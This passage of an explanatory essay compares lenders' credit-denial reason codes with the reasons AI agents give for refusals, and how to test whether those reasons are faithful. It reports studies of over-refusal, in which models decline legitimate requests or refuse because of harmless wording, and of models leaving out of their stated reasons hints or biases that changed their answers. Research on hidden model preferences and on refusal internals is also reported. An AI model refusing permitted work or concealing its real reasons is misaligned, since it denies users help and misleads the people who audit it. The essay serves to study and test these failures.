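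The same distinction is useful for an AI agent. Suppose the bookkeeper's agent refuses only if the recipient is outside the company and the invoices show home addresses, and it gives "outside recipient" as its reason. Sending the same files to a colleague would confirm that the refusal depended on the recipient. But a tester who stopped there might wrongly conclude that the agent never sends files outside the company.

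### What happens between inputs and codes

Before a lender sends an applicant the reasons for a denial, it translates the model's inputs into reason codes. Blattner and Spiess could not test this step because their data provider had required them to hide the names of some inputs, and few of the companies offered translation as a service. Their results therefore concern whether a tool can find the right inputs. A lender with an excellent tool could still send a misleading letter if it translated those inputs badly.

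They ask how much information is lost when a lender compresses 100, 1,000 or 10,000 inputs into four codes. The answer depends partly on when it does the grouping. In this invented example, a tool has divided the gap between an applicant and the reference profile among the model's inputs:

| Input | Share of the gap | Reason code |
|---|---|---|
| Card utilization | 14% | Utilization |
| Recent inquiries | 12% | Inquiries |
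| Age of oldest account | 11% | Length of credit history |
| Total card balances | 10% | Balances |
| Payments 30 days late | 9% | Late payments |
| Payments 60 days late | 9% | Late payments |
| Payments 90 days late | 8% | Late payments |
| Several hundred other inputs | 27% | Various |

If the lender picks the top four inputs and then looks up their codes, the notice does not mention late payments. If it first adds up the shares for each code, late payments come to 26 percent and lead the list. The tool's numbers are equally accurate in both cases. Picking first ranks a problem too low when the model measures it in several ways, and could easily leave out a principal reason. Nair and colleagues avoided this by grouping inputs before ranking them.

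FinRegLab considers grouping inputs carefully especially important for machine-learning models, because a single input among hundreds explains little. Grouping also makes different tools' explanations overlap more. Blattner and Spiess compared the four drivers that pairs of tools listed for the same applicant. On the complex models, two of the better SHAP tools shared 1.8 drivers on average, compared with 2.4 on the logistic regression. Sorting the inputs into 14 broad types, such as credit utilization and severe delinquency, raised the overlap on the complex models to 2.3. They concluded that much of the disagreement came from near-duplicates, such as one tool listing 30-day delinquencies and another listing 60-day ones.

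That is plausible for the good tools, but overlap rose even more between the LIME tools, from 0.3 to 1.5, and these did little better than chance at finding the right inputs. With only 14 types to choose from, two poor tools will often pick the same one. Agreement between codes is therefore weak evidence of fidelity, and an auditor who saw only the codes might think two inaccurate tools were accurate because they agreed.

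Two explanations can disagree and both be accurate. When Blattner and Spiess applied the same type of tool to different models, at most 30 percent of the drivers it identified matched. The models had learned from the same records but relied on different patterns in them. Two lenders could therefore reject the same person and truthfully give her different reasons, because a faithful reason describes what a particular model did, not what is wrong with her finances.

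A standard list also handles combinations of factors poorly. In an example from FinRegLab, late mortgage payments signal much more risk when the borrower owes $200,000 than when she owes $50,000. "Late payments" omits the amount owed, but a code for the combination might lead her to think she should pay down the mortgage quickly, even if that meant falling behind on other loans.

Zest AI has tried to test its reason codes directly. *Model Explainability—Re-explained* (2025) describes replacing all the inputs behind a stated reason with values from approved borrowers, then running the model and the explanation method again. In its illustration, Marie has a 58 percent predicted chance of default, and her top reason is recent delinquencies. With an approved borrower's delinquency record, her predicted chance falls to 27 percent and delinquencies are no longer among her top reasons. On one real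 underwriting model, the average improvement in score ranged from 15 to 53 percent across eight reasons, and each reason fell 5 to 16 places in the ranking.

This sensibly extends the Stanford work, but it is weaker evidence than Zest suggests. The fall in ranking is almost guaranteed, because a method that measures how far an applicant falls short of approved borrowers will stop listing a shortfall once it is gone. The improvement in score is more informative, but Zest does not report how much the score would have improved if it had replaced the inputs behind another reason. Blattner and Spiess included that kind of comparison, and without it a reader can't tell whether the stated reasons were the principal ones.

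Zest's test also changes one reason at a time, so it can miss interactions between reasons. If either of two problems is enough for a penalty, replacing the inputs for only one would leave the score unchanged, and a genuine reason would fail the test. In the same paper, Zest criticizes lenders that explain a model by removing one variable at a time, because that method misses interactions.

### Simple models or explained ones

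A lender could avoid many of these problems by using a model simple enough to read. The store's scorecard doesn't require a second program to estimate how it produced a score, because the points show how much each factor contributed. The lender still has to choose a reference group and decide how many reasons to give, but an auditor can check everything else with a calculator.

Most people in this debate have something to sell or defend. Zest sells complex models and explanations of them, and the Stanford study included its tools. Zest names two opponents, Agus Sudjianto, then at Wells Fargo, and Scott Zoldi of FICO, whose credit scores compete with Zest's models. It calls such critics "legacy players" in finance, a label that favors Zest as a newer company. The two camps are less separate than Zest implies, since Sudjianto co-wrote the Wells Fargo paper on Shapley values.

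Zest AI rightly points out that lenders use computers to choose reason codes even with simple models. A typical simple model still has a few dozen inputs, many of them ratios of other figures. An input with a large weight may also make little difference in practice if nearly all applicants have the same value for it, so reading the formula is not enough to understand the decisions.

A readable model is useful even when a program does the sums, because people can redo them if there is a dispute. If a program that subtracts an applicant's points from a benchmark has a bug, another person can find it. When a program estimates which of a model's 652 inputs drove a score, a critic can show that another tool gives a different answer, but may not be able to show which is right.

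Zest mainly argues that readable models are less accurate, so lenders that use them either make more bad loans or turn away more people who would have repaid. It reports that switching to its kind of model has in many cases raised approvals of Black and Hispanic borrowers by 40 percent without increasing risk. That figure comes from Zest's own work with lenders, and the paper doesn't give the details needed to check it.

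The Stanford study offers some independent evidence on accuracy. Given one person who later defaulted and one who did not, the gradient-boosted model assigned the defaulter a higher risk about 87 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for the logistic regression. That difference is valuable to a large lender. However, the gradient-boosted model had 652 inputs and the logistic regression had only 44, so some of the gap may be due to the data rather than the type of model.

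The participating companies also submitted six models of their own, one of which used just 20 inputs and a method designed for transparency. The scores aren't matched to models, but the lowest of the six was 84 percent, so the transparent model was at most about 3 points behind the best one and ahead of the logistic regression. Blattner and Spiess did not set out to evaluate readable models, and a method designed for transparency may not be fully readable. Still, Zest's claim that a more interpretable model is "almost always" significantly less accurate looks too strong.

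Zest also overstates the case for Shapley values, calling them "the only defensible way" to explain machine-learning models. LIME performed better in the perturbation test on the logistic regression, although Zest cites the Stanford study as showing that no other approach did better on simple or complex models. Zest is right that programs can calculate Shapley values exactly for models built from decision trees, but that doesn't make them the right values to calculate, because even exact values can hide the most useful reason.

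If a readable model predicts nearly as well as a complex one, it should be the easy choice for a lender. If the complex model predicts much better, using it may be worth the loss of clarity, provided that the lender tests its explanation tool on that model and tests the reason codes as well as the inputs.

The company that runs the bookkeeper's agent can't replace the language model with a scorecard, but it can have a separate program make some of the decisions. If that program checks each recipient against a list of approved addresses and logs the result, the reason "recipient not on the approved list" is as easy to verify as a scorecard sum. This would not work for judgments such as whether an invoice contains sensitive information, so the company would still have to test the agent's stated reasons for those.

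## Whether an AI agent's stated reasons are its real ones

A lender calculates a reason code from the same points that produced the score. If the woman at the department store lost 35 points for recent inquiries, that loss helped cause her denial whether or not the lender gave it as a reason. The language model behind the bookkeeper's agent writes a refusal one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on the text so far and what it learned in training. It then writes the reason the same way, without having to look up what caused the refusal.

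The reason an agent gives for refusing may be the real one, since the same network produces both the refusal and the reason, and whatever led it to refuse may also lead it to the correct explanation. But the model has also learned from human writing what people usually say when they refuse, so it can give a plausible reason whether or not it is true. We can only find out whether it is true by looking at how the agent behaves.

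### Where a refusal can come from

How much a model can report depends on what stopped the task:

| Source of the refusal | What the model has to go on | What it can report |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission | An error message, or its list of tools | That it lacks access, but often not who withheld it or why |
| Operator's instructions | The text of the instructions | The rule, unless the operator told it to keep the rule secret |
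| Separate filter | Often nothing | Nothing reliable, unless the software passes on the filter's result |
| The model's own training | No record of what it was trained on | A guess |

The operator is the company that sets up the agent, and its instructions usually come at the start of the text the model reads. If those instructions ban emailing outside recipients, the model can quote the ban. It can also report a missing permission accurately, because the mail program returns an error. In both of these easy cases, a log would be better evidence than the model's account.

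A filter runs outside the model, so a model's explanation of a filter's decision is a guess about another program. But the filter can supply its own reason. When one of Anthropic's classifiers stops an answer, the developer's software receives a policy category, such as "cyber", and a sentence of explanation. Of the four sources, this is the closest to a credit reason code, since it comes from the component that made the decision, but it is about as broad as "credit references are insufficient". It can also be hard to tell which message the reason refers to. The classifier keeps refusing the conversation until the developer removes or rewords the part that triggered it, so an earlier message may be why the latest one failed.

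Training is the hardest source to report on. Developers train models to refuse by showing them examples or rewarding good refusals, which changes billions of numbers inside the model without storing a rule that the model could look up. The remaining evidence mostly concerns refusals and decisions that come from training.

### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers often test a model's stated reasons by planting something in a question that could sway the answer, then checking whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the two best-known early studies. In one of them, from 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models hard reasoning problems with a built-in bias, such as attributing an answer to an expert or arranging the sample questions so that the right answers followed a pattern. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their step-by-step explanations never mentioned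 the bias.

Those models wrote out their steps because someone asked them to. Developers later trained "reasoning models" to write long working notes before every answer, and some people hoped these notes would be more honest. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted six kinds of hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its notes only 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 percent. The notes that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail was not a sign of honesty. In another test, models trained to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

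Young repeated the main experiment on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public. He asked each model 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favored the answer, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. An AI judge decided that their notes acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of these cases, with a range of 40 to 90 percent across models.

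Much of this apparent big improvement on 2025 probably comes from the method. Young also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found a rate of 75 percent, compared with 39 in 2025. His hints were more explicit and his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments, although the company serving the model may also have updated it. His results show how much the judging matters. For the professor hint, the AI judge found acknowledgments in 54 percent of cases, while a second method that began with a keyword search found them in 97 percent. A model can easily mention the professor without admitting that it followed him.

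Models acknowledged the hint 79 percent of the time when it was the stolen answer key, but only 36 percent of the time when it was an answer they had supposedly given earlier. If refusals work similarly, an agent would be more likely to state its real reason when that reason is misconduct than when it is an earlier refusal of a similar request.

The most worrying result for users is that the models mentioned the hint in about 88 percent of their working notes but in only 29 percent of their final answers, by a rough keyword count. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its notes and none of its answers. Young calls this suppression. A simpler explanation is that the final answer to a multiple-choice question is short and leaves most things out. Either way, the bookkeeper normally reads only the final answer, so an auditor should ask for the notes as well.

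The notes are more reliable when the model needs them to work something out. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues compared hints that contained the answer with hints that required a calculation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) extends the experiment from Google's Gemini to eleven models and again reports that when a model can't use the hint without doing the calculation, the calculation tends to appear in its notes. That is encouraging for monitoring complicated schemes, but a refusal rarely takes much calculation, and an agent can react to an outside address or an alarming word without writing anything down.

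The notes can also affect whether a model refuses. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) used prompts that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered, depending on the notes it wrote. The researchers split the notes into sentences, restarted the model ten times from the end of each sentence and recorded how often it refused. This method can show at which sentence the decision shifts, but not what made the model write that sentence.

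### Loan decisions with an unmentioned factor

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested models on a task much closer to a lender's. Seven models approved or rejected synthetic loan applications in pairs that differed in one attribute, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing. An attribute counted as a hidden factor if it significantly changed the approval rate and the models cited it in no more than 30 percent of the pairs where the two decisions differed.

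Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants. When its decision differed within a pair of these applications, it cited religion only 12 percent of the time. In one pair with the same debt-to-income ratio, the model called the ratio a serious obstacle when it rejected one application, but said good credit outweighed it when it approved the other. Two Gemma models favored formal writing by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, also without giving it as a reason.

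The model gave a plausible reason with no apparent difficulty, although the senators had hoped that having to give reasons would deter discrimination. A reader with only one of the two letters would have found nothing wrong. "Debt too high in relation to income" was true of the applicant and probably a factor in the decision, but it didn't explain why this applicant failed and the other passed.

These effects are small, and most pairs received the same decision. The method also depends on edits that change only one thing, which are hard to make. The researchers discarded 42 percent of the proposed attributes in a quality check because the edits did not isolate the attribute well enough. But the method worked well even when they instructed a Gemma model to favor or penalize certain attributes and keep this out of its reasoning, exposing 34 of 40 such preferences. An operator who tells an agent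 to hide a rule therefore can't count on it staying hidden.

### When the cited harm is gone

If a model refuses a request because the request is harmful, it should stop refusing once the harm is gone. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested this on small models they had trained to refuse. They had GPT-4o remove the harm from the harmful requests in the training data but keep everything else. For instance, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents "legally and securely".

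A version of Llama 3 refused 4 percent of these cleaned requests before the safety training and 71 percent afterward, even though the training had included ordinary helpful answers. For an older Llama 2 model, trained by a different method, the rate rose from 22 to 67 percent. The models had apparently learned to refuse partly because of harmless wording that appeared in harmful requests, such as "can you help me". If such a model told a user that it wouldn't assist with theft, its stated reason would refer to something no longer in the request.

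The figures are weak evidence about commercial models. The cleaned requests came from the same examples that the models had learned to refuse, and the training was so crude that one similarly trained Llama 3 model refused 96 percent of a set of school math problems. Xue and colleagues also didn't examine the reasons the models gave. They did establish that a refusal can come from wording that nobody would think to list as a reason.

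Larger models may refuse too broadly for a different reason. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) used an AI model to help write 1,290 cases in which a user wants to get around a rule. The rule was fair in some cases but unfair in most, for example because the authority had no standing to impose it or had changed it retroactively, or because the user had a compelling reason for an exception. They collected responses from 18 configurations of recent models, including Claude 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

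The models declined to help with 75 percent of the requests to evade a bad rule, counting replies that offered sympathy and general information but not what the user asked for. When the researchers left out cases where a helpful answer might require dangerous knowledge, the models still declined 60 percent of the time. Models differed widely, but none often helped users evade bad rules while rarely helping them evade good ones. Grok 4 helped most often with bad rules, 58 percent of the time, but it also helped users evade a third of the good ones.

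Pattison and colleagues call this blind refusal, because the models turn down the request whether or not the rule deserves to be followed. The models discussed whether the rule was legitimate in 57 percent of their responses to bad rules and in more than half of their refusals. The researchers conclude that the models can often recognize a bad rule but refuse anyway.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. A response counted as discussing the rule's legitimacy even if the model concluded that the rule was legitimate, so the 57 percent does not measure how often models agreed with the user. The AI judge also credited models with such discussions more often than human reviewers did. According to the same judge, about 70 percent of the unhelpful responses raised a separate harm, such as legal trouble for the user, though Pattison and colleagues suspect that this figure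 is too high as well.

Blind refusal is also a different fault from giving a false reason. The refusal "I don't help people get around rules" may describe the model's behavior accurately, and the user can then object to the policy. The reason would be unfaithful if it presented the refusal as a judgment about this particular rule when the result would have been the same for almost any rule. Legitimacy did make some difference, since the models helped with 25 percent of requests to evade bad rules and 4 percent of requests to evade good ones. For most of the refusals, though, users would learn little about what they could change from a discussion of the rule's merits.

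### What researchers find inside the model

Researchers can also look at the numbers a model computes as it reads a request. They often average these numbers separately for requests the model refuses and similar ones it answers, and call the difference between the two averages a direction. Adding this direction to the model's internal state usually makes the model refuse more often, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less often.

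*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports one direction for refusing and a different one for judging a request harmful. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its internal judgment of harm. A model can therefore refuse a request that it represents as harmless. If it then says the request is harmful, its stated reason contradicts its internal judgment.

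Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, asked whether a model works differently inside when it declines because it doesn't know something than when it declines for safety. They built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts, each with a request about something unknowable, a request about something sensitive, and an answerable version of both. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, the two kinds of refusal shared most of their direction in the models' internal activations. The part that distinguished "I don't know" from "I shouldn't" became prominent only in the last layers of the network. Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal first and specifying the grounds later.

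The grounds for refusal that appeared "later" were already present when the reply began, because all the measurements were taken at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The two kinds of refusal were also partly distinguishable in early layers. The order still suggests that a general tendency to refuse can build up without much connection to a specific reason.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete requests, requests beyond the model's abilities and requests for professional advice. Each kind had its own direction, yet pushing a model along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, such as by citing a policy, asking for missing context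 or changing the subject. Removing the safety direction did not eliminate the other kinds of refusal, so they don't all depend on a single mechanism.

The lesson for auditors is that an artificial intervention can change a model's explanation while leaving its refusal rate about the same. These studies don't show how often this happens without intervention, and their methods all require access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed commercial model don't have.

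### A test that removes one factor

An outsider can instead do what Arcuschin and colleagues did with loans, starting from the agent's own reasons. The tester would collect 100 refusals in which the agent cited a factor that can be changed separately, then change that factor and rerun each request. In the bookkeeper's case, this would mean replacing the outside accountant with a colleague. Suppose that 70 of the 100 refusals reverse. Suppose also that 20 reverse when the tester goes back to the original requests and removes a factor the agent didn't cite, such as the home addresses on the invoices.

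The 50-point gap is evidence that the cited factors, as a group, had much more influence than the uncited ones. If the agent had picked plausible reasons at random from each request, both numbers should have been about the same. With 100 refusals, the gap could vary by chance by roughly 12 points either way, depending on which cases were chosen, so a 50-point gap is very unlikely to be luck. With ten refusals, the margin would be nearly 40 points.

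The stated reasons may still be true for the 30 refusals that didn't reverse. As with scoring models, the agent might have had two grounds, each enough by itself, and cited only one. The tester could remove both factors from those 30 cases and see whether the refusals reverse. A reversal also doesn't prove that the cited factor was the most important one, because an untested factor might matter more.

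The tester also has to choose the uncited factor fairly. If she removes something trivial, such as the bookkeeper's greeting, almost any cited reason will seem important by comparison. It is better to remove a factor that the agent has cited in other refusals. The method also works badly when the cited factor is the whole request. Taking the bomb out of a request for bomb-making instructions leaves nothing to refuse, whatever the agent's real reason was.

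#### Random variation

Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed on a second try. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models 20 times each, at four temperatures. For 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, depending on the model, the result changed at least once between refusing, partly complying and complying. Even at temperature zero, where a model always picks its likeliest next word, the result changed for 5 to 12 percent of the prompts. Some of those changes were errors by the AI judge that sorted the replies.

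Results varied most in unclear cases. Of 112 requests involving copyrighted material, 89 percent were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 results agreed. This variation is a bigger problem for the removal test because the tester starts with refusals. Some will be borderline requests that the agent happened to refuse, and a few would go through unchanged on a second try.

Suppose that 15 of the 100 refusals reverse when the tester simply runs them again. If removing a factor would truly reverse a share *r*, and chance reverses a share *q* of the rest, she will observe

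$$r+(1-r)\,q$$

With *q* at 0.15, an observed 70 percent means a true share of about 65 percent, and an observed 20 percent means about 6 percent, so the true gap is about 59 points rather than the observed 50. Randomness that affects both versions equally makes the reasons look less faithful than they are. It can create a false gap only if the tester treats the versions differently, for instance by trying the cited one three times and counting it as a success if any try succeeds.

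Repeating each version helps. For one Llama model, Larsen found that a single run matched the majority result 99 percent of the time at temperature zero, but only 90 percent at the highest temperature he tested. Three runs at that temperature still reached only about 95 percent. An agent that takes many steps probably varies more than a model answering one prompt, so testers should measure the variation before deciding how many runs they need.

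#### Changes in wording

Removing a factor from a request also changes its wording, which can itself affect whether a model refuses. When Xue and colleagues paraphrased their cleaned requests more and more loosely, refusals by the Llama 3 model fell from 71 to 45 percent, although the requests were already harmless. A tester who removed a cited harm and also reworded the sentence could wrongly attribute the whole drop in refusals to removing the harm. Sensitivity to framing also varies by model. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that when researchers gave models a social or demographic persona, one Gemma 2 model wrongly refused 13 percent of the time on a task about offensive language, while the newer Llama models almost never did.

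The tester can guard against this by adding a version that changes the same words but keeps the factor. She would replace the accountant's address with another outside address. The full test would then look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the request | Reversals out of 100 refusals |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, run again | 15 |
| Cited factor reworded but still present | 18 |
| Uncited factor removed | 20 |
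| Cited factor removed | 70 |

If the second row had been 60 instead of 18, most of the effect would have come from the editing.

Rastogi (2026) ran a similar test in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* and found how much this control matters. He asked small open models to answer questions by choosing among short profiles, then to name a profile they had ruled out and say what it lacked. One model ruled out a film, saying its profile didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence stating the death, the model switched to that film. When he instead added an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, the model kept its first choice.

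Across 387 such cases from three models, the results supported the stated reasons. When only one of the two sentences changed the choice, the sentence supplying the missing fact did so about 3.6 times as often as the irrelevant one. But the effect was not statistically clear in three other models, or when there were six profiles instead of four. Rastogi's firmest result was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect when he added it to the profile the model had complained about than to one it hadn't mentioned. This means that editing the profile a model names can change its decision even if the edit is unrelated to its complaint.

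He also found that, in 17 percent of the responses that could be checked, his own program had recorded the model as choosing the option it had just rejected. Uncorrected, this error would have raised the number of significant results from four to six. About a third of the models' specific complaints were wrong because the profile contained the fact that the model called missing. Testers can catch such reasons without an experiment, so they should first check whether the cited factor is in the request.

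Models seem to be poor at predicting how they would have acted, so asking the agent whether it would have sent the invoices to a colleague is easier than running the request but less reliable. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), researchers gave two models a picture and a text, asked how they would answer with only one of them, and then took the other away. They tried several wordings of the question. The answers changed more than the models had predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and less in only 4. Dropping one reassuring phrase from the question tripled the predicted change on a set of films, from 10 to 32 percent. An agent's account of what it would have done is also generated text, and the tester still has to run the request to check it.

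### People make up reasons too

One could object that this standard is unfair, because people's reasons are also partly made up after the fact. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people often sincerely cite factors that had little to do with their choices. A loan officer who rejects an applicant out of dislike may believe the reason was the applicant's references. Credit law has nonetheless accepted loan officers' reasons for fifty years without requiring them to prove what they were thinking.

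The reply is a good answer to anyone who would ignore an agent's reasons until they are perfectly faithful. No human institution could meet that standard, and reasons that are right most of the time can still help a bookkeeper find the problem. The reply also suggests that it is fairer to compare a language model to the loan officer than to the scorecard.

An agent's reasons may still deserve less trust than a loan officer's. The law never relied on the officer's word alone. Terry Fischl's lawyers, for instance, could question a GMAC employee at trial. Officers also differ, so one officer's unstated prejudice affects only that officer's applicants. A model used by a thousand companies applies the same unstated preference at all of them, and a shift of 3 or 4 points, too small to notice in one branch office, would change a great many decisions in total.

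An AI agent's stated reasons are easier to test than a loan officer's in one respect. A loan officer who is shown the same application with one fact changed can't be expected to have forgotten the first version. An agent can evaluate the changed request with no memory of the first, provided someone has kept the original request and a working copy of the system that refused it.

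## What a reason lets the refused person do

A reason can be specific and accurately describe how the model reached its decision, yet still be useless to the applicant, depending on what she wants to do. She may want to correct false information the lender relied on, or improve her chances before she applies again. Or she may accept the facts but contest the decision, because she thinks the lender judged them badly or had no right to use them.

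### One notice, three uses

Notices based on credit scores often give a reason such as "proportion of balances to credit limits too high". Suppose an applicant's credit report shows that she owes $3,600 on a card with a $4,000 limit and $1,000 on a card with a $1,000 limit, so she appears to be using 92 percent of her credit. But the second card's limit is really $6,000, and the correct figure is 46 percent.

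The notice works well for correcting this error. She can order her free credit report, look up two balances and two limits, and spot the wrong one. She doesn't need to know the lender's cut-off or how many points she lost. If the notice included the 92 percent figure the lender used, she could see at once that it was wrong, but lenders don't have to include it.

The reason is less useful for improving her chances. Unlike "length of residence", it at least shows what she should lower, but she can't tell how low the proportion has to be, or whether lowering it would be enough. She could also easily make things worse. If she paid off the second card and closed it, she would owe $1,000 less, but her $3,600 balance would be 90 percent of her remaining limit. A new card would lower the proportion, but applying for it would add an inquiry to her file.

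The notice is almost useless for contesting the decision. Suppose the 92 percent figure was correct, but only because the bank reported her balances the day before she paid them in full, as she does every month. To argue that the lender should have ignored the figure, she would want to know how much it counted and what else the lender considered. She would also need someone who could change the decision. The standard form names the federal agency that enforces the ban on discrimination, but it doesn't name anyone who would reconsider her application.

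### Paths to approval within a year

In their study of explanation tools, Blattner and Spiess also asked the participating companies how each of the 3,000 rejected applicants could get approved within 12 months, preferably with no more than four changes. They then made the proposed changes in the applicant's data and checked whether the predicted chance of default fell below 10 percent. Using the same people's earlier records, they could also compare each proposed change with the changes that really happen in a year.

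| Model | Proposals | Changes per applicant | Applicants approved afterward | Changes outside the range seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Average | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Logistic regression | Most successful | 4 | 100% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | Least successful | 4 | 6% | 21% |
| Gradient-boosted | Average | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Gradient-boosted | Most successful | 235 | 98% | 28% |
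| Gradient-boosted | Least successful | 4 | 7% | 16% |
| Neural network | Average | 137 | 27% | 43% |
| Neural network | Most successful | 538 | 73% | 31% |
| Neural network | Least successful | 4 | 16% | 27% |

Most of the advice that got applicants approved was impossible to follow. On the gradient-boosted model, one tool got 98 percent of applicants approved, but it changed 235 inputs for each of them. On the logistic regression, another tool got everyone approved with only four changes each, but about half of those changes were bigger or smaller than any in the records.

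Changing four inputs often failed on the complex models because those models spread similar information over hundreds of inputs. If a tool edits the number of payments 30 days late and leaves every related input alone, the prediction barely changes. But someone who pays off a card changes her balances, her utilization and perhaps several other figures at once, so the test may understate what a sensible action could achieve. The changes also failed for some applicants because they were too far from approval.

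The companies' own models gave somewhat better results. Three changes per applicant got 31 percent of people approved under one model and 27 percent under another, and almost all of those changes were within the observed range. Those approved had probably only just missed the threshold. The comparison between models is rough, because a threshold of 10 percent is stricter for some models than for others.

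Blattner and Spiess also compared each company's advice with the four inputs it had named as driving the rejection. On the complex models, the two lists typically shared one input, and for more than a third of applicants they shared none. Different companies' advice for the same person usually didn't overlap. Some of this disagreement may be superficial, since the researchers didn't check whether the inputs were closely related. Still, an applicant who treats the reasons for her denial as a list of things to fix will often work on the wrong things.

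### Reasons that change nothing

Computer scientists call a person's ability to turn a bad decision into a good one recourse. Most methods for finding it look for the smallest change that would work. Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, instead ask how likely a person is to succeed if she changes one factor without knowing by how much, which is roughly the position of someone with a denial notice. A factor's responsiveness score is

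$$\mu=\frac{\text{possible new values that lead to approval}}{\text{all possible new values}}$$

In their example, the model turns down a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. It would approve the same person with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three lower loan counts therefore lead to approval, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Adding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age scores 0 because nobody can choose to change it.

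Cheon and her co-authors trained models on three public credit datasets. For each person the models denied, the researchers used SHAP, a package that estimates Shapley values, to identify the four most important factors, then tried every possible value of each factor.

| Data | Model | Could qualify by changing one factor | Could not qualify whatever they changed | None of the four SHAP reasons was enough alone |
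|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (5,842 people) | Logistic regression | 41% | 22% | 77% |
| Home-equity credit | Gradient-boosted | 25% | 53% | 82% |
| "Give me credit" (120,268 people) | Logistic regression | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| "Give me credit" | Gradient-boosted | 76% | 12% | 43% |
| German credit (1,000 people) | Logistic regression | 74% | 7% | 100% |
| German credit | Gradient-boosted | 68% | 12% | 99% |

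The last column makes SHAP look worse than it is, because some applicants had no single change that would work. In the first row, this was true of 59 percent of the denied applicants, so no list of reasons could have given them one. For a little over half of the other 41 percent, SHAP listed a factor that worked. That share was about three-quarters on the "Give me credit" data and almost zero on the German data. Dropping factors that people can't change, such as age, helped only partly. The share of useless lists fell from 100 to 65 percent for the logistic regression on the German data, and from 77 to 70 percent on the home-equity data.

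The researchers also tested utilization, the factor in the notice above, on the "Give me credit" data, this time with exact figures instead of simplified categories. Utilization was among the SHAP reasons for 32 percent of the people whom the gradient-boosted model denied, but a change in utilization alone could have led to approval for only 11 percent of those people. One applicant was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have approved this person at 66 percent or at 50 percent, but not at 55, so continuing to pay down the balance, as the notice seems to recommend, could have turned an approval back into a denial.

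Another applicant, with a monthly income of $4,100, could have been approved by changing income alone only if they had earned at least $581 less. Barocas and colleagues had given advice to earn less as an example of something no real credit model would be allowed to learn. They may still be right about real lenders, since Cheon and her co-authors didn't constrain their models as the Wells Fargo researchers had. A lender could rule out both oddities by requiring that higher income or lower utilization never reduces an applicant's chance of approval.

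Cheon and colleagues propose listing factors by responsiveness instead. If no change would help the applicant, they suggest that the lender withhold the explanation and alert the model's developers or a regulator. This would be better for people who want to improve their chances, but much worse for people with grounds to contest the decision. In one of their examples, a model denies everyone aged 60 or over, however much they have saved. A 65-year-old would have no factor to change, so she would get no explanation. But she needs to know that age was the reason, because federal law restricts age discrimination in lending. Regulation B also wouldn't allow the lender to withhold the explanation, because a lender may not leave out a principal reason. The notice should give responsive factors as advice, in addition to the reasons for the denial and clearly separate from them.

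### What the advice takes for granted

Even advice that works in the data can fail in life. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions behind it:

- A change in the data corresponds to something a person can do.
- The lender's data are enough to compare a change in one factor with a change in another.
- The credit decision is separate from the rest of the person's life.
- The model stays the same, responds to each factor in one direction, and only decides yes or no.

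They use income and time in a job to show the problem with the assumption about actions. Suppose a lender gives one point for each $1,000 of income and five points for each year in the current job, and requires 60 points (the numbers are invented). An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for two years has 50 points. According to a counterfactual explanation, she would have qualified with $10,000 more in income.

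| What she does | Income | Years in job | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $40,000 | 2 | 50 |
| Takes a better-paid job | $52,000 | 0 | 52 |
| Waits a year and gets a small raise | $45,000 | 3 | 60 |

Suppose a lender tells an applicant to increase her income. A $5,000 raise at her current job would be enough, but if she takes a new job that pays $12,000 more, the lender still turns her down because she has lost her two years in the old job. The explanation was correct about the model, but "increase income" isn't an action, and the actions that increase income can also change other factors in the decision.

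She might not even know that her time in the job counted, because a notice lists only what hurt the application. She can't tell from it which of her strengths she needs to keep. Even a lender that warned her to stay in her job would know nothing about the rest of her life. She may want the new job for its health insurance, in which case staying in the old one to get a loan would leave her worse off.

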